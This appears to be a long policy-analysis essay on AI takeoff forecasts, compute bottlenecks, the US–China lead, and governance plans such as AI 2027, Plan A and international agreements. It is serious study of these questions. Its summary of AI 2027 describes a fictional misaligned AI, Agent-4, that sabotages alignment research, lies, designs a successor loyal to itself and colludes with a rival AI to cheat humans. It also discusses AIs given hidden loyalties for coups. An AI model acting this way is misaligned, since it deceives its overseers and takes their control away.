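In August 2026 the three forecasters gave these dates for the Automated Coder, after adjusting the model's results by hand:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

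The dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by a government ban or an agreement between companies would not make them wrong.

Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, which put his median about a year after his median for the Automated Coder. His median for expert-level AI was less than two and a half years away, which meant early 2029 at the latest. The previous December, Lifland had estimated how long the whole period from Automated Coder to superintelligence would last. The model gave a 26% chance of less than a year and a 43% chance of less than three years. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs and makes better chips or speeds up the wider economy.

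Halstead's adjustments to the model rely directly on judgement. To allow for faster chip production, he gave each simulated future an equal chance of a two-year cap, a five-year cap, a ten-year cap or no cap on the time from Automated Coder to expert-level AI. At least half of his takeoffs therefore reach expert-level AI within five years, whatever the rest of the model does. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum, to allow for unforeseen delays.

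Three months later the forecasts changed sharply. By then, METR had published its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by 1.7x. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and their estimates of the chance of expert-level AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

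One of their methods kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7x figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. The 1.7x figure is uncertain. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of the total acceleration falls from 2x to 1.4x if the comparison includes other companies' models. If the true effect of AI is smaller than 1.7x, the method kept futures in which progress is too fast.

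Some informed readers revised their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a bit under half. He also reports that Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay argued for gradual progress, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. This is less of a reversal than it sounds, because Christiano's old definition of a slow takeoff allowed for extraordinary growth.

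These revisions went both ways. The first version of the AI Futures Model put full coding automation three to five years later than the group had forecast when "AI 2027" came out, mostly because the forecasters had changed the modelling. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts that change this much within months can still be the best available, but plans should allow for further revisions.

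There is some evidence about the accuracy of AI forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. Their scenario was too fast, but by much less than many people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. AI experts had underestimated it, and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, did worse. Only the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

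None of these scores tests the forecasts of takeoff, since no takeoff has happened. Kokotajlo says he trusts the model less about takeoff itself than about when takeoff will begin. According to the model's documentation, only some of its settings come from data and the rest are guesses. The model is most useful for showing which guesses matter. Someone who doubts that research taste will improve quickly can change that one setting and see the predicted takeoff lengthen from months to decades.

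Some conclusions do not seem to depend on a model's details. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters instead of 33. In most of its simulations, AI software becomes between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035, even without fully automated coding or superhuman taste. Extremely powerful AI could therefore arrive within a decade without a runaway feedback loop, which would give people years rather than months to adapt.

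### Davidson's estimates

Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI takeoff, produced an influential earlier model. It estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could do any cognitive task, and how much less would be enough to automate a fifth of tasks. The takeoff was the time it took to cross the gap between them. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, gave these probabilities, assuming that such an AI arrives by 2100:

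| Time from 20% to 100% automation | Of cognitive work in the economy | Of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 10% | not given |
| Under 1 year | 25% | 10% |
| Under 3 years | 50% | 30% |
| Under 10 years | 80% | 70% |

The first column of probabilities gives faster takeoffs because Davidson expected AI research to be automated earlier than other work. By the time AI can do a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks, it is already speeding up its own development. The period measured for AI research starts sooner, so it is longer. The first column is more useful for estimating how much warning society will get, while the second is more useful to people who work at AI companies.

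Davidson's model originally predicted that such an AI would arrive in about 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, updating the model with the faster growth since then moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden, writing for the research group Forethought, asked a narrower question. Suppose AI has taken over AI research but the supply of chips stops growing. How far could better software alone take it? The crucial quantity is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Since better software also means more AI researchers, each doubling takes

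2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 1.2, each takes about 11% less time and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each takes about 19% more and the explosion fizzles. Their plausible range for r ran from 0.4 to 3.6, so the past data they relied on do not show which side of 1 it is on.

They concluded that there was roughly a 60% chance of fitting more than three years' worth of recent AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance of fitting more than ten. Three years of progress in one is very fast, but it may not be enough to reach superintelligence. The takeoff might then have a fast stretch followed by a slower one, with some time to take stock in between.

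Surveys provide less information about takeoff than about arrival dates. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them, and a 60% chance within thirty. Opinions have shifted since then. The panel in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, surveyed in April and May 2026, had raised its expectations of AI's impact by 2040 in nine months. Answers also depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for machines that can do everything people can was 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about occupations.

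### Whether research runs short of computing power

The strongest technical objection to a short takeoff is that ideas need testing, and even a million AI researchers might have to wait for the same chips to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a common simple assumption, in which the rate of software progress is

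√(labour × computing power for experiments).

On this assumption, more labour always helps, but with diminishing returns. Suppose instead that the two are harder to substitute for each other, so that progress is 2 / (1/labour + 1/computing power). With computing power fixed at 1, the results are:

| Labour | Cotra's assumption | Harder to substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
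| 100 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 2.0 |

Under the second assumption, more AI labour can at most double the speed of research. The research speeds predicted by the two assumptions differ by less than a factor of two when labour has grown tenfold, which is roughly where the most optimistic accounts put Anthropic today. They differ by a factor of 16 when labour has grown a thousandfold, so today's data may fit both assumptions without settling how takeoff will go.

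In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline analysis, it did so easily. When they accounted for experiments on frontier models needing more computing power as the models grow, the two became complements, and a software explosion looked unlikely. The study shows that the answer depends on how experiments are modelled, but with so few companies and such different results, it does not settle the question.

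More recently, METR's report on Anthropic found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, according to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Cotra calculates that doubling the pace of overall progress would require software to improve two to three times as fast, because the growth of training hardware has not sped up. Software progress scales with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Ideas also run out sooner at the higher speed, so by now the figure might be about ten. Anthropic staff reported a 12x speedup in informal polls.

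Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds this implausible, because even a sevenfold speed-up of researchers would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to giving up its AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to keep the newest AI. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3x. But the question compared the newest AI with an older one, GPT-5.2, so the answer leaves out whatever help the older AI already gave.

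Tadepalli's other explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is that the company has more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training hardware, but not in hardware for experiments. Faster growth there is likely, because a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas would want to run more tests. It would also be hard to sustain, because the supply of chips is limited. If Tadepalli is right, the feedback loop contributed less to the recent acceleration than the AI Futures Project thinks, and a takeoff would run into a chip shortage sooner.

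The bottleneck may ease as AIs get better. They might choose experiments so well that they need fewer of them, or turn to research that needs more thought and less hardware. Lifland cites the second possibility as a reason to expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts. Both possibilities depend on AIs having good research taste, which is harder to measure than coding ability.

### AI as a normal technology

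Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a short window. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity and the internet. It distinguishes progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from adoption by people and organisations, which is slow. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, and they think safety rules and the consequences of mistakes will slow it most where the stakes are highest. In their view, power over the world would come from deployment, so there would be many chances to correct errors. They favour making society resilient over controlling who builds superintelligence.

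The argument that AI will diffuse slowly is convincing for hospitals and courts. It is weaker for AI research, where the company that builds a new model can start using it the same day, without regulatory approval or a redesigned factory. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research therefore needs very little diffusion to start.

The sceptics may have a stronger case about what happens after AI research is automated. A superhuman AI researcher is not automatically a superhuman doctor, general or diplomat. Tadepalli points out that the AI Futures Model treats gaining those other abilities as more AI research, whereas sceptics expect it to require data that only experience outside the laboratory can provide. METR examined only AI research at Anthropic, so its report does not address this question. But an AI would not need to master everything before it became dangerous. Skill at hacking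 and persuasion, neither of which requires a factory, might be enough, as Sotala argued.

### The lead beside the window

How long the first project can be careful also depends on its lead. The AI Futures Project put the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones in August 2026, based on a combined index of benchmark results. It has also published a figure of four months for the same index, but said this was probably too low because China did not seem to have a model as strong as the best American one from four months earlier.

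Suppose the lead stays at four to seven months. In the default path of the AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2040", the step from expert-level AI to superintelligence takes two months, so the leader would finish it before its rival began. If the step takes a year, the leader will be between a third and three fifths of the way through when its rival starts, and if it takes ten years, the leader will be at most 6% of the way through.

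The lead could grow during a takeoff, because the two countries have very different amounts of hardware. The AI Futures Project thinks China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. On Cotra's assumption, a project with a tenth of the leader's hardware and equally good researchers would improve its software about a third as fast. Once AIs do the research, they also need chips to run, so the project might improve its software only a tenth as fast.

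The lead could also vanish. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a Superhuman AI Researcher, and perhaps the AI itself. Leads between American companies are even less dependable. Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind's public models looked far behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's in the spring of 2026, yet were close by November. Catching up should have been difficult if AI-assisted research already gave the front-runners a growing advantage. The gap between the companies' unreleased models may be wider, but outsiders can't measure it.

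### What fits into two months, a year or ten years

The value of each window depends on which of Soares's conditions for survival could be met in it. Nobody has measured how long most of these conditions would take to meet, so the entries below are rough judgements. For comparison, METR took 11 weeks to investigate one question at one company, and the European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

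| Condition | Two months | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a plan that works with an early, limited AI | Carry out an existing plan | Revise it after a few tests | Develop several and compare them |
| The leading organisation accepts the plan | Only if it already does | Persuade or replace its managers | Possible, but each new management must be persuaded again |
| It has enough time, through its lead or everyone's caution | A lead of four months is enough | The same lead pays for a third of the time | No lead lasts; rivals must be cautious too |
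| Governments do not blunder | Emergency orders, with little expert advice | A hurried law or a limited deal between two countries | Treaties and trained inspectors, but also several changes of government |
| Alignment researchers have a central role | Only those who are already there | Move staff and hire a few more | Train a new generation |
| Researchers foresee the lethal problems | Look for problems they already know | Study one or two new models | Study many models, though none may be superintelligent |
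| Their work is productive | Run tests prepared in advance | Finish a few research projects | Abandon a failed approach and start another |
| Enough of the work can happen in parallel | All of it must | A few steps can depend on earlier ones | Long chains of dependent steps are possible |
| Much of the work comes before the dangerous AI | Nearly all of it must | Most of it must | Less of it must, if nobody deploys the AI meanwhile |
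| The team cares in the right way | No time to change it | Change the leaders | Change the culture, for better or worse |
| Managers can tell real solutions from false ones | Trust their own staff | Get one or two outside reviews | See which earlier solutions held up |
| Staff notice warnings and others listen | Only if they already have the authority to stop work | Set up a way to report problems | Protect people who speak out by law |
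| The team does not split or leak | Lock the doors | Repair the worst security holes | Very hard; people leave and ideas spread |

Most of the items in the two-month column would have to be finished before the takeoff began. A well-intentioned project that planned to do its safety work during such a takeoff would be relying on the work of others, or on luck. A ten-year takeoff is much better for research and governments, but it makes it harder to keep secrets and to keep one careful group in charge.

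AI could increase how much work fits into the window. If it made alignment researchers ten times as fast, they could do 20 months of thinking in two months, but training runs, outside reviews and negotiations would not speed up in the same way. The researchers would also have to trust the work of AIs whose alignment was in doubt, and checking that work properly could take up most of the time it saved.

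## Scenarios and plans: one project, several, or an agreement

Even a perfect forecast of the window would not show what people would do with it, so some researchers explore that by writing scenarios, detailed stories in which every step has to follow from the ones before. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues use scenarios to test policy proposals, a method they call "scenario scrutiny".

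Writing out a scenario is a good way to find missing steps in a plan. For example, "If the AI looks dangerous, stop and fix it" leaves out what a rival two months behind does during the repair, and someone writing the scenario has to fill that in. But a scenario is poor evidence of what is likely, because each added detail makes the whole story less probable. It also can't prove that a step is necessary, since somebody else might write an equally consistent story without it.

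### Two endings to one story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In September 2027 OpenBrain builds Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any human and runs as 300,000 copies. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and did not reliably distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. Agent-4 plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4 rather than the company.

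OpenBrain then finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some alignment tasks, which suggests but doesn't prove that the noise is disrupting deliberate sabotage. A whistleblower leaks the warning, and a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The story has a different ending for each outcome of the vote.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
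|---|---|---|
| The vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down |
| Response to the warning signs | Quick fixes that make the signs go away | Cut the copies' shared memory, bring in outside researchers, catch Agent-4 lying and shut it down |
| The next AI | Agent-5, which Agent-4 designs to serve itself | Safer-1, a weaker AI that reasons in readable English |
| The lead over China | Grows to three months, and the President refuses China's offer of a pause | Disappears, until OpenBrain gets its American rivals' chips |
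| The deal between the two countries' AIs | Both are misaligned and agree to cheat the humans | The American AI is aligned, the Chinese one is not, and they divide up the resources of space |
| Who ends up in control | A misaligned AI, which kills almost everyone in 2030 | The committee, at least at first |

In both endings, the first project has the same people and the same serious flaw in its AI. Humanity survives in only one ending because two committee members vote differently.

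The better ending also needs a good deal of luck. It depends on isolated copies of Agent-4 contradicting each other when researchers question them. OpenBrain loses its entire lead while making the repair, so the President shuts down five rival American projects and has most of their chips sold to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Researchers then find a way to train an aligned AI within about three months of the vote. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that they make optimistic assumptions about alignment in this ending, and they do not recommend either ending as a plan.

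Even the slowdown ending of AI 2027 may not be benign. A committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, controls the superintelligence. AI 2027 suggests that the committee might hand its power to elected institutions or keep it indefinitely. The American and Chinese AIs secretly plan a coup that brings down China's government in 2030, and other countries join a world government under obvious American control.

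### One Western project or several

The slowdown ending turns out well because the President merges the American projects, but merging projects might be a bad idea in general. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine this question in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

A merger would end most of the racing between Western companies. The gain may be modest, because governments could regulate several projects instead, and competitors have some reason to examine each other's systems and publish safety research. A merger could ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead, leaving more time to pause later. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the American supply. Pausing would also be politically harder for a project whose purpose was to beat China.

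The effect on security is just as unclear. A single project would have fewer security systems to break into and could get the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and some weaknesses grow with the number of staff and buildings. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably make theft harder for most attackers, but might not stop China, which would put more effort into stealing from the merged project.

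They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No other Western company would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best AI, which would leave the rest of the world relatively weaker. It would also work more closely with the government, since there is only one President to deal with. For these reasons they lean against centralising, though they call the question very unclear and warn against confidence that a merger would be good.

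They also say they could be wrong, for instance if governments can secure one project but not five, or cannot regulate companies well enough to prevent reckless racing. Their conclusion also depends on their estimate that the chance of doom from misalignment is below 10%. Someone who thinks misalignment is much more likely than dictatorship might accept more concentrated power in return for a small gain in safety.

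Another objection is that more projects mean more chances to build a misaligned AI. How strong this objection is depends on whether one such AI is enough for a catastrophe. Suppose each project has an independent 10% chance of building one:

| What a catastrophe requires | One project | Five projects |
|---|---|---|
| At least one misaligned AI | 10% | 41% |
| A majority of the AIs misaligned | 10% | 0.9% |

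Several projects are much safer than one if aligned AIs can contain a misaligned one, and much more dangerous if they can't. In practice the differences would be smaller, because companies use similar methods and may all make the same mistake. If all five AIs shared a flaw or none did, the risk would be 10% in every case. Racing might also push each project's risk above 10%, and the AIs may not oppose each other, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

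A close race also leaves less time to fix a flawed AI. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the story of *AI 2027* so that two American competitors are each only a month behind OpenBrain. If OpenBrain spent three months fixing Agent-4, both competitors could overtake it unless they stopped too.

Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. They suggest that a single project could be limited to basic training and safety testing, and required to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Rules could also bar it from lobbying or investing in the media. But they have not seen a convincing answer to what would stop a project from ignoring such rules once it had become very powerful. With several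 projects, each attempt to train a much more capable AI could require a central body's approval. The leading project could also be required to sell its competitors the models it trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one, which would limit its lead.

### An obedient AI in the wrong hands

An aligned AI would help its developers seize power if they wanted it to. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought examined how a small group might use AI to stage a coup. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and soldiers or officials who refuse can make one fail. If AI does their work, the group no longer needs their cooperation.

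They describe three ways this could happen. The head of a state or company could replace people with AIs that openly obey one leader. Someone inside a company could give its AIs a hidden loyalty, which the AIs might pass on to the successors they help design. Or a few people could keep for themselves an AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

*AI 2027* argues that if the company's rules tell its AI to obey the chief executive, the chief executive can order it to make the next AI secretly loyal, and that this would probably be legal. In the slowdown ending, every committee member can read the records of everyone's conversations with the AI. That makes it hard for one member to plot against the others, but it does not protect the public if the whole committee agrees to keep power.

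Better alignment increases the danger of a coup in one respect, because a would-be dictator needs AIs that reliably obey. But some alignment research also helps prevent coups, since methods that reveal whether an AI is secretly working against its developers might also reveal whether it is secretly working for one of them. Developers could train AIs to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, though the people who approve these measures may be the ones whose power they limit.

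### Plan A: slow down together

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario of what it thinks should happen. In it, the United States and China make a deal, called Plan A, that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains that in the story the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries behave realistically and sometimes try to cheat.

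Its main steps are these:

1. In the late 2020s the United States offers China a deal. China agrees because it also fears losing control of AI, and because it is behind and would prefer an enforced tie.
2. Both countries declare their computing power and stop training new AIs for about six months in 2029.
3. They take control of the supply of new chips and track down existing ones through sales records and power use. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%. The chips go to data centres that the other country's inspectors can monitor.
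4. Training resumes, with nearly all research open to the public. Both countries raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate.
5. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling at the level of the best human experts. Billions of these AIs work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while other companies' and countries' AIs watch them.
6. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Humans still make ordinary policy. Superintelligence comes after this.

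The plan is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the economy in this scenario roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

The most unusual part of the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* is its open research. Anyone could buy computing time and run experiments on the newest AIs, but nobody could take away the files that make up a trained AI. Outside experts could then check a company's argument that its system is safe, instead of relying on employees with an interest in the answer. Companies would also have less reason to race. Today a company might adopt a method that gives it an advantage over competitors even though the method makes its AI's reasoning unreadable. If competitors could copy the method at once, the company would lose a way to monitor its AI and gain very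 little.

Openness could also let secret projects learn from the same research. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives a very rough estimate that 67% of new algorithmic progress would leak. This would fall to 47% if only approved reports and the researchers themselves could leave the data centres, and to 14% if the researchers had to stay inside. The plan still favours openness, on the grounds that bad regulation is a greater worry than secret projects.

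A limit of about one megabyte a second on data leaving the research centres is supposed to keep the AIs from leaking. That still allows about 32 terabytes a year, so thieves who could use the whole connection could steal a ten-terabyte AI in about four months. Alexander writes that it would take decades, which would be true if the AIs were much larger or if thieves could use only a small part of the connection without being noticed.

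### Undoing progress, and how Plan A could fail

Plan A includes a way to go back, called "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". *A short summary of AI 2040*, by an outside reader, quotes the details. China puts its new data centres in Canada, and the United States puts its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, the United States and Canada will try to seize the Chinese machines, and China will destroy them first. The same happens in reverse in Mongolia, so neither side can keep the hardware for a renewed race.

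This works only if governments would destroy machines that their economies depend on. It would not erase published algorithms or stolen copies of an AI. It also offers little protection after step 6, since AIs that control nuclear weapons may be able to stop anyone from destroying the data centres.

Building so many data centres creates a danger that Davidson compares to dry tinder. If the deal fails and the machines survive, the new race will be faster than the one the deal replaced. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts that Plan A's build-up is worthwhile only if three conditions all hold: fast progress brings large benefits, verification is reliable, and the plan for destroying the machines is reliable.

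According to the summary, the plan could also fail if countries refuse the deal, monitoring technology takes longer to develop than expected, or alignment research gets too little money. The authors worry most about a harmful AI getting past all the safeguards. The summary's author responds that the present situation is worse. That may be true, but it is no reason to prefer Plan A to a different agreement.

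The authors largely set aside the problem of getting the United States to agree. They expect the leading AI companies to oppose the plan strongly. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought a government would have no reason to make a deal with China unless it feared superintelligence, and that one fearful enough to make the deal would simply take over the companies.

### Plan S: stop

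The AI Futures Project's Plan S is a full stop, in which countries would ban research that needs large amounts of computing power. Inspectors could verify the ban without seeing anyone's algorithms. The group would prefer Plan S if it thought that a deal would be stable and that training better AIs early on would do little for safety. It chose Plan A because it expects even a well-run Plan S to collapse into another race, plausibly within about a decade. Nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted about thirty years, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two.

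Plan A's own deal has to last about eleven years, from 2029 to 2040. Countries may have more reason to keep a deal that is making them rich, and alignment research may have advanced further by the time it breaks down. But the AIs would be far more capable by then, so a collapse could be more dangerous.

Another argument for a deadline is that inspectors would miss 1.5% of chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country using those chips in secret would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion. The longer an agreement holds back legal AI, the more likely a secret project is to overtake it.

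The most detailed proposal for a stop comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would sort training runs by the number of calculations they use:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
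| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025 whose training used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing AIs. Nobody could keep more than 16 high-end chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, outside monitored buildings. The United States and China would lead the agreement and enforce it worldwide, starting with diplomacy and sanctions and going further if necessary. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up.

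The agreement also bans research into more efficient algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a system that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need fewer than 10²² and could go entirely unmonitored. They think inspectors could enforce the ban partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

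The ban would end once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and there was broad consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. That could take decades. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the monitoring, but argue that without an agreement, one to ten people might control the first superintelligence.

Their draft probably already needs to be stricter. They wanted to stop AI progress before anyone trained a system that could do much of the work of AI research. They write that if such systems already exist, governments must also control how people run AIs, which would be more intrusive. Companies have since begun to give AIs a substantial share of AI research.

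### A monopoly shared between countries

Will MacAskill proposes a different kind of agreement in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). A group of democracies would build superintelligence together and ban large training runs outside the project. He models the project on Intelsat, an international organisation that began in the 1960s to run communications satellites.

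The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. Other countries, including China, could join later. Those that stayed out but stopped training advanced AI would get cheap access to the project's AI and a share of the profits.

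The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most things alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders, so at least five other founders would have to agree. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares, but their shares would carry no votes. If they bought all of them, the American portion of the votes could rise to 68%, and only the founders' rule would then prevent the United States from making major decisions alone.

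MacAskill proposes safeguards in addition to votes. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut them down. If the technology allows, each founding country would hold part of the encrypted AI, and nobody could use it unless two thirds of those countries agreed. These measures could stop the United States from seizing the project, as long as it could not disable the switches or copy the AI first.

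Unlike the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the project would speed up AI at first, because it would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts this speedup because a project far ahead of everyone else can stop when it needs to. But a rival such as China might respond by racing or attacking, as it might to any bid for a monopoly.

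MacAskill tentatively thinks this is the best feasible option. Hadshar and Davidson, who work at the same organisation, lean against a single Western project. All three want to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence. Their disagreement is largely over whether the other founders could restrain the United States once the project had become powerful.

### Plans for when fewer people care

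Governments may agree to none of this. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, asks what to do with different amounts of political will:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, through a strong international agreement | About ten years |
| B | The American government, which treats a lead for its companies as a top security priority | One to three years |
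| C | The leading company, which spends much of its lead on safety | Two to nine months |
| D | Ten to thirty people inside a leading company that mostly does not share their concern | Whatever they can do along the way, with about 3% of its computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | None set aside |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He thinks safety efforts should mainly go towards Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important.

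These numbers are one person's judgement, and they do not show that political will alone would reduce the risk from 75% to 7%, because a world that can agree on Plan A is probably more competent in other ways too. The numbers still illustrate how a well-intentioned first project can fail. In Plan C, the leading company cares about safety and acts on it but has only a few months.

Holden Karnofsky is more hopeful about modest efforts. In *Success without dignity*, he argues that people have a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows. The title is a reply to Yudkowsky, who uses "dignity" for how well humanity behaves in the face of likely defeat. Karnofsky suggests that fairly simple precautions might be enough to keep AIs of roughly human ability safe, and that those AIs could then do much of the research needed to make stronger ones safe.

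He prefers the word "playbook" to "plan", because a plan suggests that failure is nearly certain unless people achieve several particular goals. He thinks each useful measure improves the odds but isn't indispensable, so his view is at least partly that there is more than one way to succeed. This view depends on early AIs being honest enough to help, but in *AI 2027* Agent-4 is already sabotaging alignment research at that stage.

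Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* has a similar aim for early AI systems. Developers who can't guarantee that an AI is aligned could still build many safeguards to catch and correct a misaligned one, as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. This can work only while the AI is too weak to evade every safeguard.

Other company plans leave less room for failure. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* identifies eight conditions in Google's April 2025 plan and argues that the plan fails if any one of them does not hold. But some of the conditions can be met in more than one way. For example, one holds if developers can align the AI that helps with later alignment work, or if that AI's misalignment is easy to spot.

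### What players do when they act it out

Whoever writes a scenario decides what everyone in it does. In a tabletop exercise, different people play the companies and governments, so nobody controls the whole story. *AI 2027* was written while its team ran such exercises.

The best-known series is Intelligence Rising, in which players develop AI, compete and negotiate over several imagined years. In 2024 Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described patterns from 43 games played over four years. Races tended to destabilise the imagined world. Players often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Cybersecurity was critical, and sudden crises could change the course of a game. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

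The games are weak evidence about how likely any of this is. Players are not risking their careers or their countries, and the rules include assumptions about how dangerous AI is. The findings come from the people who ran the games rather than from a controlled experiment. But the games suggest that reaching an agreement is easier than keeping it, which is a problem for any plan that needs a decade of cooperation.

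### What happens if a step fails

The plans differ in whose good intentions they depend on and in whether anyone can recover from a mistake. The entries below simplify each plan and assume that the people carrying it out are reasonably competent.

| Plan | Who must be well-intentioned | What must work, in order | If one step fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Most of a small committee, twice: when it slows down and when it gives up power | Notice the flaw, stop, regain the lead, align the next AI, share power | Takeover by an AI, or lasting rule by the committee |
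| One Western project | Its leaders and the government that oversees it | Set limits on its power, secure it, align its AI, keep sharing access | No other Western project can expose or replace it |
| Several regulated projects | Regulators, and enough companies to make the rules work | Agree on rules, enforce them on everyone, align each dangerous AI | Others may contain the damage, unless one bad AI is enough |
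| MacAskill's project | Enough founders to restrain the United States | Form the group, ban outside training, get far ahead, use the lead for safety | Founders can shut it down, if the switches still work |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | The American government; China can be selfish | Make the deal, find the chips, raise the ceiling, contain expert-level AIs, solve alignment, hand over | Countries can pause or destroy the data centres, but probably not after the handover |
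| Plan S or the MIRI agreement | The leading governments; AI companies only have to obey | Make the deal, find the chips, stop training and research, enforce this worldwide, solve alignment, resume | The race restarts, with weaker AIs than under Plan A |
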